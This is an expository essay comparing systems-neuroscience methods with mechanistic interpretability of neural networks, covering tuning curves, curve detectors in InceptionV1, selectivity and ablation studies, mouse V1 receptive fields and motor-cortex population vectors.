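# How neuroscience methods and researchers have shaped mechanistic interpretability

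## What interpretability researchers and neuroscientists each study

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how an artificial neural network's internal representations and computations produce its behaviour. Systems neuroscientists study how groups of neurons in a brain together produce perception, memory and action. Both study systems in which a very large number of simple parts, connected by wiring that nobody designed, do something complicated. They record the parts while varying the input, look for patterns, and then disturb something to see what changes. Interpretability researchers took some of their methods directly from neuroscience, and a number of neuroscientists have switched to studying artificial networks.

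### Units, features and circuits

An artificial neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic part is the unit, or artificial neuron. In the simplest common design, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is called the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

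Take a unit that detects cars. Suppose the layer before it has one unit for wheels, with activation $x_1$, and one for car windows, with activation $x_2$. The car unit computes

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

Set both weights to 1 and the constant $b$ to −4. A photograph of a car, with wheels at 3 and windows at 2, gives 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the car unit is active. A bicycle gives 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, and the unit outputs zero. The numbers here are invented, but the unit is real. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced one in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found that it looks for wheels in the lower part of its patch of the image and windows in the upper part. (Each weight in such a network is really a small grid of weights, one per relative position, so the unit can distinguish top from bottom.)

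A training program sets these weights by adjusting them little by little, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but a description of the trained network runs to millions of weights. Interpretability researchers mostly study the weights.

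The activations of a layer with 500 units form a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in that space, meaning a particular weighted combination of units. Sometimes the direction corresponds to a single unit, as with the car detector. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. In the car example, the circuit consists of the wheel, window and car features and the weights between them.

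In the next layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several units that mostly detect dogs. Units like these, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, are called polysemantic. The arrangement is an example of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly so. The overlap does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, but it makes the network much harder to interpret, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

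Researchers have not settled what counts as a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Olah considered several definitions. Defining a feature as "a property that people can articulate" excludes anything humans fail to understand, while "any function of the input" includes arbitrary mixtures such as a car-and-cat detector. Olah preferred "whatever independent parts a representation decomposes into", but admitted that this was fuzzy. The field also still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

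### The transformer and its residual stream

Large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes text as tokens, either words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then revises that list layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. The list for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sports meaning, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The attention layers alternate with layers of ordinary units, much like the car detector, that process each token separately.

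All these layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In the account of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream at any point is just a sum,

$$x = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_k$$

where $x_0$ is the token's embedding and each $o$ is the output of one earlier layer. One consequence matters a good deal for comparisons with brains. Someone could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read and write it to match, and leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was. So the 300th number in the stream has no special standing, and nothing in the stream corresponds to a cell. Researchers who want to know what the stream carries have to go looking for directions.

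### What systems neuroscientists measure

Neurons in a brain signal largely by spikes, brief electrical pulses. A typical experiment in systems neuroscience presents stimuli to an animal, records its behaviour, and counts spikes from as many neurons as the equipment can reach. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) report one of the largest efforts so far in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. A stimulus appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse received water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. For stretches of trials, the stimulus appeared on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse could also use its expectation of where the stimulus would appear to choose correctly more often.

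The teams inserted Neuropixels probes, thin needles with many recording sites, 699 times and covered 279 brain areas. Software sorted the spikes into 621,733 "units", which are clusters of spikes that may come from more than one cell. Only 75,708 passed the quality checks as single neurons, about 545 per mouse, in a brain that has tens of millions, and usually only two probes recorded at once. Even so, the map showed signals about the stimulus appearing briefly in visual areas and then spreading to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, while signals about the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. The equipment keeps improving, and in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded on 3,072 channels from two probes, across more than 20 regions.

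Recordings alone cannot show whether an animal needs the recorded activity for a behaviour. Meshulam and colleagues note that experimenters have sometimes silenced regions whose activity seemed to reflect a decision, with little effect on behaviour. Neuroscientists therefore also intervene with lesions, drugs, electrical stimulation, and optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off.

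Neuroscientists have also changed what they look for in the recordings. Under the old neuron doctrine, the single neuron was the functional unit of the nervous system, and each had a receptive field, the particular feature of the world that activates it. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits this view with a huge expansion of knowledge, above all in early visual cortex, but also describes its limits. The activity of neurons in motor cortex turned out to correlate with both high-level properties of a movement, such as its speed, and low-level ones, such as muscle force, and these correlations shifted over time. Many researchers moved to population codes, in which many cells carry information jointly, and then to dynamics, the way a whole pattern of activity evolves. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, a review of work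 on motor cortex, contrasts asking which movement parameters are involved with asking how function evolves in time, but treats the two approaches as complementary. The dynamical view now "permeates systems neuroscience", according to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that work on vision networks repeated much of this history despite the precedents. Researchers found units that responded to recognisable objects, and only later showed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted its importance for the task.

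### Networks as a natural science

In 2020, most interpretability researchers were looking for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed treating single units and even single weights as worth thousands of hours of study, much as early microscopists treated cells. They made three claims. The first was that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand in the same way. The third, universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

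They labelled all this speculative. They were following the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. His third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

Interpretability had no agreed objects of study, methods or ways to judge a result. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues' larger proposal was a third standard of evidence, taken from natural science. Researchers would study a network as they would an organism and make claims about it that an experiment could refute. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

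Olah and colleagues' best case was a family of units in InceptionV1 that detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. They looked at which photographs activated the units, tested them with artificial curves, rotated images until one unit stopped responding and the next one started, and worked out from the weights how the units detect curves. They also set weights by hand to implement the same method, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence about one family of features in one network. Their evidence for universality was much weaker. They had found similar low-level detectors in a handful of vision networks, and they themselves called this evidence anecdotal. They also conceded that a statement about a small circuit covers far less than a statement about a model's behaviour, and they could only hope that the small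 statements would add up to large ones. Six years later, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* still describes the field as largely qualitative. Olah and colleagues had already responded to that criticism by pointing out that the discovery of cells was qualitative too.

### Olah's list of advantages

A year after the circuits proposal, Olah wrote a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), on why interpretability work seemed so much easier than a neuroscientist's. It opens with a disclaimer ("I don't know anything much about actual neuroscience") and lists six advantages that interpretability researchers have.

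Two of them concern observation. A researcher can record every unit in a network, without noise, for as many stimuli as time and computing allow, and can return later to the same units, unchanged. The researcher also has all the weights. Neuroscientists are still working towards the connectome, the full map of connections in a brain, and Jain and Lichtman (2026) put the number of synapses in a human brain in the trillions. Olah noted that even a complete map would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits.

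Interpretability researchers also have the advantage of far fewer distinct units to learn about, because image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture. Olah compared about 1,000 such units in the early layers of InceptionV1 with some 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex.

Interpretability researchers can also experiment on networks. In feature visualization, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the image to raise a unit's activation, so what appears in the image is there because it excited the unit, apart from the effects of constraints that keep the image legible. Researchers can also delete a unit, fix its value or rewrite individual weights, which is finer control than optogenetics allows. Different laboratories can study the identical network, whereas a neuron that one laboratory describes soon becomes unavailable to the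 others. Olah added the ethical advantage that no animals suffer, though he noted that networks might one day deserve moral consideration themselves.

The list was right about access and still is, but access was never the only difficulty. Recording in neuroscience has improved enormously over the past decade, while a mechanistic theory that links computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive", as Ba (2025) puts it in *Mechanistic Interpretability*. Exact interventions have a similar limit. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers delete attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) from a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. The researchers know exactly what they changed inside the model, but they still can't infer the deleted part's function directly from the result.

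The list also assumes that units are the right things to record, which superposition undermines. If the network's real variables are directions that nobody has found yet, researchers still have to find them after recording every unit, and they learn little from a weight until they know what it connects. By 2022 Olah was calling the search for interpretable variables arguably "the central task", and was also stressing that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension. However many stimuli researchers test, they therefore cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

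Some of the advantages are smaller outside image networks. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and a residual stream 12,288 numbers wide. Elhage and colleagues give the usual ratio as four units per dimension of the stream in each layer, which would give GPT-3 about 4.7 million units, too many to study one at a time. A model that many researchers study in common is useful only to those who have its weights, and only until the field moves to a newer one. After that, how much of the work still applies depends on universality, the least supported of the 2020 claims.

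The list omits what neuroscientists have and interpretability researchers lack, such as established habits for judging whether a neuron does what someone says it does. Olah and colleagues had acknowledged this difference a year earlier. The list also omits what each field hopes to understand. In 2026 Olah, by then a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a keynote at Cosyne, the main conference in computational and systems neuroscience. He asked the audience for help with language models, arguing in part that they are easier to study than brains. A neuroscientist who attended, writing in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), agreed with the technical argument but thought it didn't suit the audience, because the people most interested in intelligent systems had mostly left for AI already and those who remained wanted to understand animals. The same attendee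 reported that a hostile question drew applause.

### Three kinds of influence

When a method in interpretability resembles one in neuroscience, the resemblance can have come about in quite different ways.

Researchers borrow directly when they take a method or idea from neuroscience and leave evidence of it, such as a citation or an acknowledgement. Olah and colleagues clearly did this in their work on curve detectors. They describe several of their tests, including tuning curves, as classic methods of visual neuroscience, and they thank the vision scientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves. According to Keller and Eisenmann, similarity analysis also came from neuroscience. It compares two systems by looking at which inputs each one represents alike.

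Independent reinvention means that both fields arrived at much the same method separately, and probes may be an example. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some variable from a network's activations. Keller and Eisenmann call linear probes essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which neuroscientists train a classifier on brain-scan patterns to tell, for example, what a person was looking at. This similarity doesn't show that the two fields developed the method independently, because the inventors of one version may have known about the other, or both groups may have taken the same standard tool from statistics.

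An analogy after the fact is one that someone notices once the work already exists. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge strongly amplified, and the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. The Cosyne attendee compared such features to the "grandmother cell", neuroscience's half-joking name for a neuron devoted to a single concept. Such a comparison may later suggest a good experiment, but it is not evidence that neuroscience shaped the original result.

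Shared vocabulary is weak evidence for any of these. Olah and colleagues took the term "circuit motif", for a pattern of connections that recurs in many circuits, from systems biology. In his 2022 note, Olah mainly compares a neural network to software. The weights are a compiled program, the activations are its memory, and the researcher is a programmer trying to work out what it does without the source code.

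## Tuning curves and selective neurons

A tuning curve is a plot of how strongly a neuron responds as one property of the stimulus varies. To measure one in V1, a neuroscientist first finds the neuron's receptive field, usually defined as the patch of the visual field where a stimulus can affect the neuron. The neuroscientist then shows a bar of light in that patch at 0°, 15°, 30° and so on up to 165°, keeping its length, width and brightness the same. Because the neuron's response to the same bar varies, the neuroscientist repeats each orientation several times and plots the average number of spikes. A V1 neuron might fire 40 spikes a second at 45°, 20 at 30° and 60°, and hardly any at 135°. Its preferred orientation is then 45°, and the width of the curve's peak shows how sharply the neuron is tuned.

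David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made oriented bars a standard stimulus. From the late 1950s they recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing them bars and edges, and distinguished two kinds of cell. In the textbook account, given in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, a simple cell responds to an edge at a specific position in its receptive field, while a complex cell responds to an edge of its preferred orientation anywhere in the field. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell does this by combining the outputs of several simple cells. Recent imaging of synapses in mice suggests that orientation tuning originates in the visual cortex itself, according to The Transmitter's *Visual cortex*.

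A simple cell has excitatory regions, where light raises its response, and inhibitory regions, where light lowers it. *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings* states that the shape of these regions determines which orientation the cell responds to, and their width determines whether it responds to fine or coarse patterns. Units in the first layer of an image network often develop much the same arrangement, with positive weights on one strip of pixels and negative weights on the next.

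*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that measuring what single neurons respond to became the usual first step in studying a nervous system and led to several Nobel Prizes. The procedure is easier with an artificial neural network, because its units respond without noise and each stimulus needs to be shown only once. Researchers have since drawn tuning curves for features in language models, including features that respond to the number of characters in a line of text.

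### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In 2020 Olah's team published a long study of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network trained only to identify what was in photographs. The study concentrated on ten units in one layer. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether units in image networks detect anything a person could name. The team chose curves as a test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges, they are easy to draw, and the units that detect them are only a few layers above the pixels.

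Saying that a unit detects curves can mean several things. The unit might respond to the curves themselves or to something that usually accompanies them. It might respond to curves of every colour and size or only some, and it might also respond to things other than curves. The team tested each possibility separately.

Feature visualization produced a curve every time, even when the team optimized the images to differ from one another. If a unit responded about equally to curves and to dogs' ears, some of the images should have shown ears. But the method finds only what activates a unit most strongly, and the unit could behave quite differently at the activation levels that ordinary photographs produce.

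The team therefore examined how one unit, 3b:379, responded to the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. The unit's total before the cut-off at zero averaged about −200, and it fired in just 11% of cases. Strong responses were much rarer than weak ones, and the strongest came from patches with a clear curve at the unit's preferred orientation. Curves that were too flat or slightly rotated gave weak responses, and straight lines tended to leave the unit near zero. Curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation pushed it furthest below zero.

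Many of the patches at the top of the list showed clocks, so the unit might have detected clocks. To check, the team multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight to the unit, which gives each lower unit's exact contribution to the unit's total input. They turned these contributions into an image, which showed that the curves in the photographs drove the response.

A member of the team then sorted more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and patches with no curve. The unit's activations separated the four groups well. The unit also fired at many patches he had labelled as having no curve, but the contribution images revealed faint curves in many of them. By then he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. The team called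 the unit a superhuman curve detector in these cases. They may be right, but they judged the mismatches between his labels and the unit's activations partly from pictures of the unit's own inputs.

When 3b:379 fires, it usually fires weakly, and only a small share of those weak responses are to curves. The team argued for weighting each response by its size, because a large activation has more effect on the next layer. An activation of size $a$ with probability $p(a)$ then counts as $a \times p(a)$. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that set the unit off by mistake, and the claim that the unit detects only curves depends on that explanation.

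To make the tuning curves, the team rotated natural images and plotted the responses of all ten units together. The plot has to cover the full 360° because a curve, unlike a bar, looks different after half a turn. Each unit's response formed a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. Similar plots for earlier layers showed that curve detectors there also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, a response that is absent in the later layer.

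Because photographs are not labelled with the radius of each curve, the team also drew its own stimuli, modelled on experiments that had tested animal neurons for curve detection. The drawings varied in orientation and radius, and some raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The units responded to a wide range of radii and even somewhat to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius.

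This tolerance suggested that the units might respond to any shape with the right orientation, so the team tested them with angles. A unit responded when one side of an angle lined up with part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. When the team rounded the angle off in steps, the strongest response grew with each step. So the units respond to curvature as well as orientation. They are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved the response by several standard deviations.

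### "Jennifer Aniston" cells and multimodal units

Some neurons respond to much more abstract things than bars and curves. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One cell responded to many photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to photographs and drawings of Halle Berry and to her written name.

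In 2021, researchers at OpenAI described comparable units in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes one unit that fires for photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and for an image of the word "Spider-Man". Another fires for yellow things and for the written words "lemon" and "banana". The researchers called such units multimodal. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah added that every network of this kind they looked at had a unit for Donald Trump, while only some had one for Barack Obama or Hillary Clinton. He attributed this to Trump's prominence at the time, which suggests that a network develops a unit for a person who appears often enough in its training data.

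The human cells and the CLIP units both respond to one person across very different images, including written names. Neither result shows a true grandmother cell, which would respond to nothing else. An experimenter can show a patient only a small sample of the people and things the patient knows. If a cell responds to one picture in a hundred, and that rate holds for everything else, it will respond to many things nobody tested.

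Researchers can test a network unit far more widely than a biological neuron, and units that respond to only one thing are hard to find. Knauer and Rodner's *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) looked for them in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records from a hospital emergency department and measured how strongly each of its 2,304 units was associated with each category of diagnosis. They scored selectivity as the share of a unit's association that goes to one category, so a grandmother cell would score close to 1. Most units were not selective at all and the highest score was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes a few units in large language models that were easy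 to interpret and a vast majority that were polysemantic, "an incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts. Amodei presents this as the reason Anthropic turned from single units to combinations of them.

### A number for selectivity

Tuning curves are awkward to compare across thousands of units, so researchers often reduce a unit's responses to one number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, took theirs from neuroscience and cite the work they adapted. For an image network that sorts pictures into classes, they defined the class selectivity index as

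$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation on all the other classes. If a unit averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else, its index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and a unit with the same average response to every class scores 0.

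The index can undervalue a useful unit. The image dataset CIFAR-10 has six classes of animal and four of vehicle. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle. Its highest class mean is 5 and the mean of the other nine classes is about 2.8, so it scores only 0.29, though it separates animals from vehicles perfectly. Morcos and colleagues recognised this weakness. They repeated their experiments with mutual information, which does reflect how informative such a unit is, and got similar results.

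### Whether selective units matter more

Researchers who explain a network by its most selective units assume that those units are important. Morcos and colleagues tested this by ablating each unit in turn, setting its output to zero and measuring how much the network's errors on new images increased. They then compared each unit's importance with its selectivity using rank correlation, which ranges from −1, if more selective units are always less important, to 1, if they are always more important. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. On ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others.

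Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They worked partly with a version of AlexNet, an older image network, that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The overall figure barely changed because a 23-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers it by only about 0.06 points.

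Zhou and colleagues found that, for over half the units in the last layer they examined, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing units at random made a negligible difference.

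The largest accuracy loss among 365 classes will always look bad partly by chance, especially with 200 test images per class. But chance does not explain why the damaged classes matched what the units respond to. Removing the waterfall unit, for example, also hurt accuracy on fountains and hot springs. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the original finding that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but showed that it is a reasonably good guide to the largest loss on any one class. The second result is a good reason to keep studying selective units. However, Leavitt and Morcos noticed that the class that suffers is not always the one the unit is most selective for.

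Leavitt and Morcos, then at Facebook, thought that ablation could not settle the question. If several units do the same job, removing one of them shows little effect, however important the job is. Ablation also shows only what happens when a trained network loses a unit it has come to depend on, and it can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. So they changed the training. A network normally learns by reducing its classification error, and they added a second term,

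$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

With a negative $\alpha$, training pushes selectivity down, and with a positive one it pushes selectivity up.

The networks needed very little class selectivity. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut the average index by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. In another, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity improved accuracy by over 2%. Raising selectivity, even by small amounts, reduced accuracy in every network. The penalty could have shifted selectivity into weighted combinations of units, which the index doesn't measure, but selectivity also fell in the most selective combinations Leavitt and Morcos could find.

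This is the best evidence on the question because it comes from changing selectivity directly. But it only covers selectivity for classes, and interpretability researchers often care about other features. Curves appear in photographs of clocks, dogs and cars, so a good curve detector should score low on the class index, and training that penalizes class selectivity might leave it untouched. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, who found that removing units sharply tuned to orientation did more damage than removing weakly tuned ones. They also cite mixed results on language. One group found that removing units selective for linguistic features hurt a model more than removing other units. Another removed a well-known unit that tracks whether a text is positive or negative, and the effects were ambiguous.

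More recently, *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compared the selectivity of features in GPT-2 small, an early language model, with their effect on its output. The model completed sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active features, and picked the ten features that responded most selectively to a particular name as the answer. For each feature, Munigety divided its mean activation when the name was the right answer by its mean when the same name was the wrong one. The ratios were about 322 for the Sid feature and 165 for the Eve feature, and below 20 for most of the others. Munigety then removed each feature and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. The correlation between the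 ratio and this fall was −0.56, so removing the most selective features tended to have less effect.

Ten features are too few to support that conclusion. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 9% of the time. The correlation also depends on three features with extreme ratios, those for Sid, Eve and Adam, and is about +0.49 among the other seven. A ratio becomes enormous when its denominator is close to zero, so the extreme values may be a poor measure of how the features differ in practice. The feature for Dan, the least selective of the ten, also had one of the smallest effects. Munigety's other finding is more secure. With fifteen of these name features removed at once, the model still got 98% of the test sentences right, so it clearly has other ways to find the answer.

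### From networks to the mouse visual cortex

Some have said that the influence also runs from networks to brains. In January 2021, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* introduced a kind of unit that researchers had unexpectedly found while cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1. The fifteen units they found respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and to smooth, coarse patterns on the other. For example, a photograph of a hummingbird in sharp focus against a blurred background will activate one.

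"High-Low Frequency Detectors" plots tuning curves for fifteen units, using drawn patterns that varied in orientation and in how much the two sides differed. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle. In the layer below, one group of units responds to fine patterns and another to coarse ones. The weights show that each detector adds the first group's responses on one side and the second group's on the other. The next layer uses the result mainly to find the boundaries of objects. The paper also reports similar units in three other networks, about a third of the way through each, and speculates that they might be common in natural vision too.

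Olah said in the 2024 interview that follow-up work had discovered high-low frequency detectors "in rats or mice", which would mean they were found in artificial networks before they were found in brains. He most likely meant a finding by Ding, Tran and colleagues that reached a journal in February 2026. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes neurons in V1 with a two-part receptive field. The researchers found them while studying how much an image can change while a neuron keeps responding strongly to it, not while looking for high-low frequency detectors. They chose a method that would not require them to guess the answer beforehand.

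Researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of neurons at a time with a microscope that detects activity as changes in fluorescence. Overnight they trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, and used it as a "digital twin" for experiments that would take far too long in an animal. For each neuron they synthesized the image that most excited its twin, much as in feature visualization. They then made 20 more images, as different from one another as possible, that still produced at least 85% of the twin's maximum response. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. Averaged over 500 neurons, responses to the 20 images were 75% of the response to the best image, close to the prediction.

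For many neurons, the 20 images varied in one part of the receptive field and stayed the same in the other. Each of these neurons responded to almost any piece of a certain texture in the first part but needed a particular pattern in the second. About 77% of neurons responded best when the part with the texture had the finer detail. Ding and colleagues also ran the twins on pictures of objects and backgrounds filled with stripes. Nearly all the simulated V1 neurons responded most to a picture that contained a boundary, often one where only the fineness of the stripes changed. The division into two parts was confirmed in the animals, but the result about boundaries comes only from the model.

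Ding and colleagues say in their discussion that their finding "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. They make the comparison only there, so it is an analogy made after the fact. The resemblance is also partial, since the 2021 article does not report that one side of a detector tolerates shifts while the other needs a fixed pattern. Artificial networks did contribute to the discovery, but as tools for modelling neurons and synthesizing images.

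Ding and colleagues also used their method to test Hubel and Wiesel's idea that tolerant neurons are built from less tolerant ones. The test requires both the responses and the wiring of the same cells, which they had for one mouse, though for only 19 neurons on the sending side of a connection. They scored each neuron by how varied the images that excited it were, on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. On average, the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher than the sending neuron. For pairs that passed close to each other without connecting, the average difference was 0.14.

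## Population codes and neurons that respond to many things

Many neurons are tuned so broadly that an observer could not infer what the animal is seeing or doing from any one of them. It is often possible to infer this from their combined activity, which is then called a population code. The classic demonstration comes from the part of motor cortex that controls the arm.

### The population vector

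Georgopoulos (1986), working with Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner, trained rhesus monkeys to reach from a central button to whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. The team recorded 282 neurons in motor cortex, and 224 of them followed a simple rule. A neuron's firing rate depended on the angle $\theta$ between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction:

$$\text{rate} = b + k\cos\theta$$

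Here $b$ is a baseline and $k$ is the most the rate rises or falls from it. One neuron had a baseline of 17.4 impulses a second and a $k$ of 17.3, so its predicted rate ran from almost zero to nearly 35. A cosine is a very broad tuning curve, and a movement 30° away from the preferred direction still produces 87% of the maximum rise. The team found no neurons that fired for only one or two neighbouring directions, yet the monkeys reached accurately.

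To recover the direction, the team treated each neuron as an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the difference between the neuron's firing rate and its baseline, and the arrow points the opposite way when the rate is below baseline. The sum of all the arrows is the population vector.

Take four imaginary neurons in two dimensions, each with a baseline of 10 and a $k$ of 8, and a movement at 30°.

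| Preferred direction | Rate | Rate minus baseline | Arrow (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 16.9 | 6.9 | (6.9, 0) |
| 90° | 14 | 4 | (0, 4) |
| 180° | 3.1 | −6.9 | (6.9, 0) |
| 270° | 6 | −4 | (0, 4) |

The arrows add up to about (13.9, 8), which points at 30°. The second neuron's firing rate alone would not be enough to identify this direction, because the neuron also fires at 14 for a movement at 150°. If the first neuron fired three extra impulses, the estimate would fall to about 25°. In a large population, such errors tend to cancel if they are independent. The method also needs preferred directions that are spread fairly evenly; without the first neuron, the sum would point at 49°.

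The preferred directions of the 224 real neurons covered the whole range, and the monkey's movement generally fell inside a 95% confidence cone around the population vector. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* reports that Georgopoulos had found much the same in earlier experiments with movements on a flat surface, where about 75% of the active cells had orderly directional tuning. In those experiments, the vector predicted the movement before the arm began to move. When a monkey had to wait up to three seconds before reaching, the vector pointed towards the coming movement during the wait.

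The x-coordinate in the worked example is the first neuron's firing rate minus the third's. An interpretability researcher would call that weighted combination a direction in activation space. The experimenter does this arithmetic, and the recordings don't show that anything in the monkey adds up arrows. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* argues for a different account of the same part of the brain.

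### Mixed selectivity

The motor neurons above each respond to one variable, direction. Neurons in prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, often respond to several variables at once, such as what an animal saw, which task it is doing and what it is about to do. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes linear from nonlinear mixed selectivity. In the linear kind, the neuron's response is a weighted sum of its responses to each variable. The paper's example is a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. In the nonlinear kind, no such sum describes the response, as with a neuron that fires only when a particular cue appears in a particular context.

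Nonlinear mixing makes some tasks possible for a simple downstream neuron. In an example from Miller and Fusi (2013), an animal sees picture A or B and then picture A′ or B′. It should respond to the pairs A–A′ and B–B′ but not to the other two. Suppose one neuron outputs $c = 1$ for A and 0 for B, and another outputs $t = 1$ for A′ and 0 for B′. A downstream neuron fires if a weighted sum of these inputs exceeds a threshold. The sums are $w_c + w_t$ and 0 for the correct pairs, and $w_c$ and $w_t$ for the wrong pairs. Both sets add up to the same total, so if both correct pairs exceed the threshold, at least one wrong pair does too.

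Adding a third neuron, $m$, that fires only when A′ follows A solves the problem. The sum $2m - c - t$ is 0 for both correct pairs and −1 for both wrong ones, so a threshold of −0.5 separates them. With only $c$ and $t$, the four pairs are the corners of a flat rectangle. The mixed neuron lifts one corner out of the plane, which lets the downstream neuron separate the corners into any two groups.

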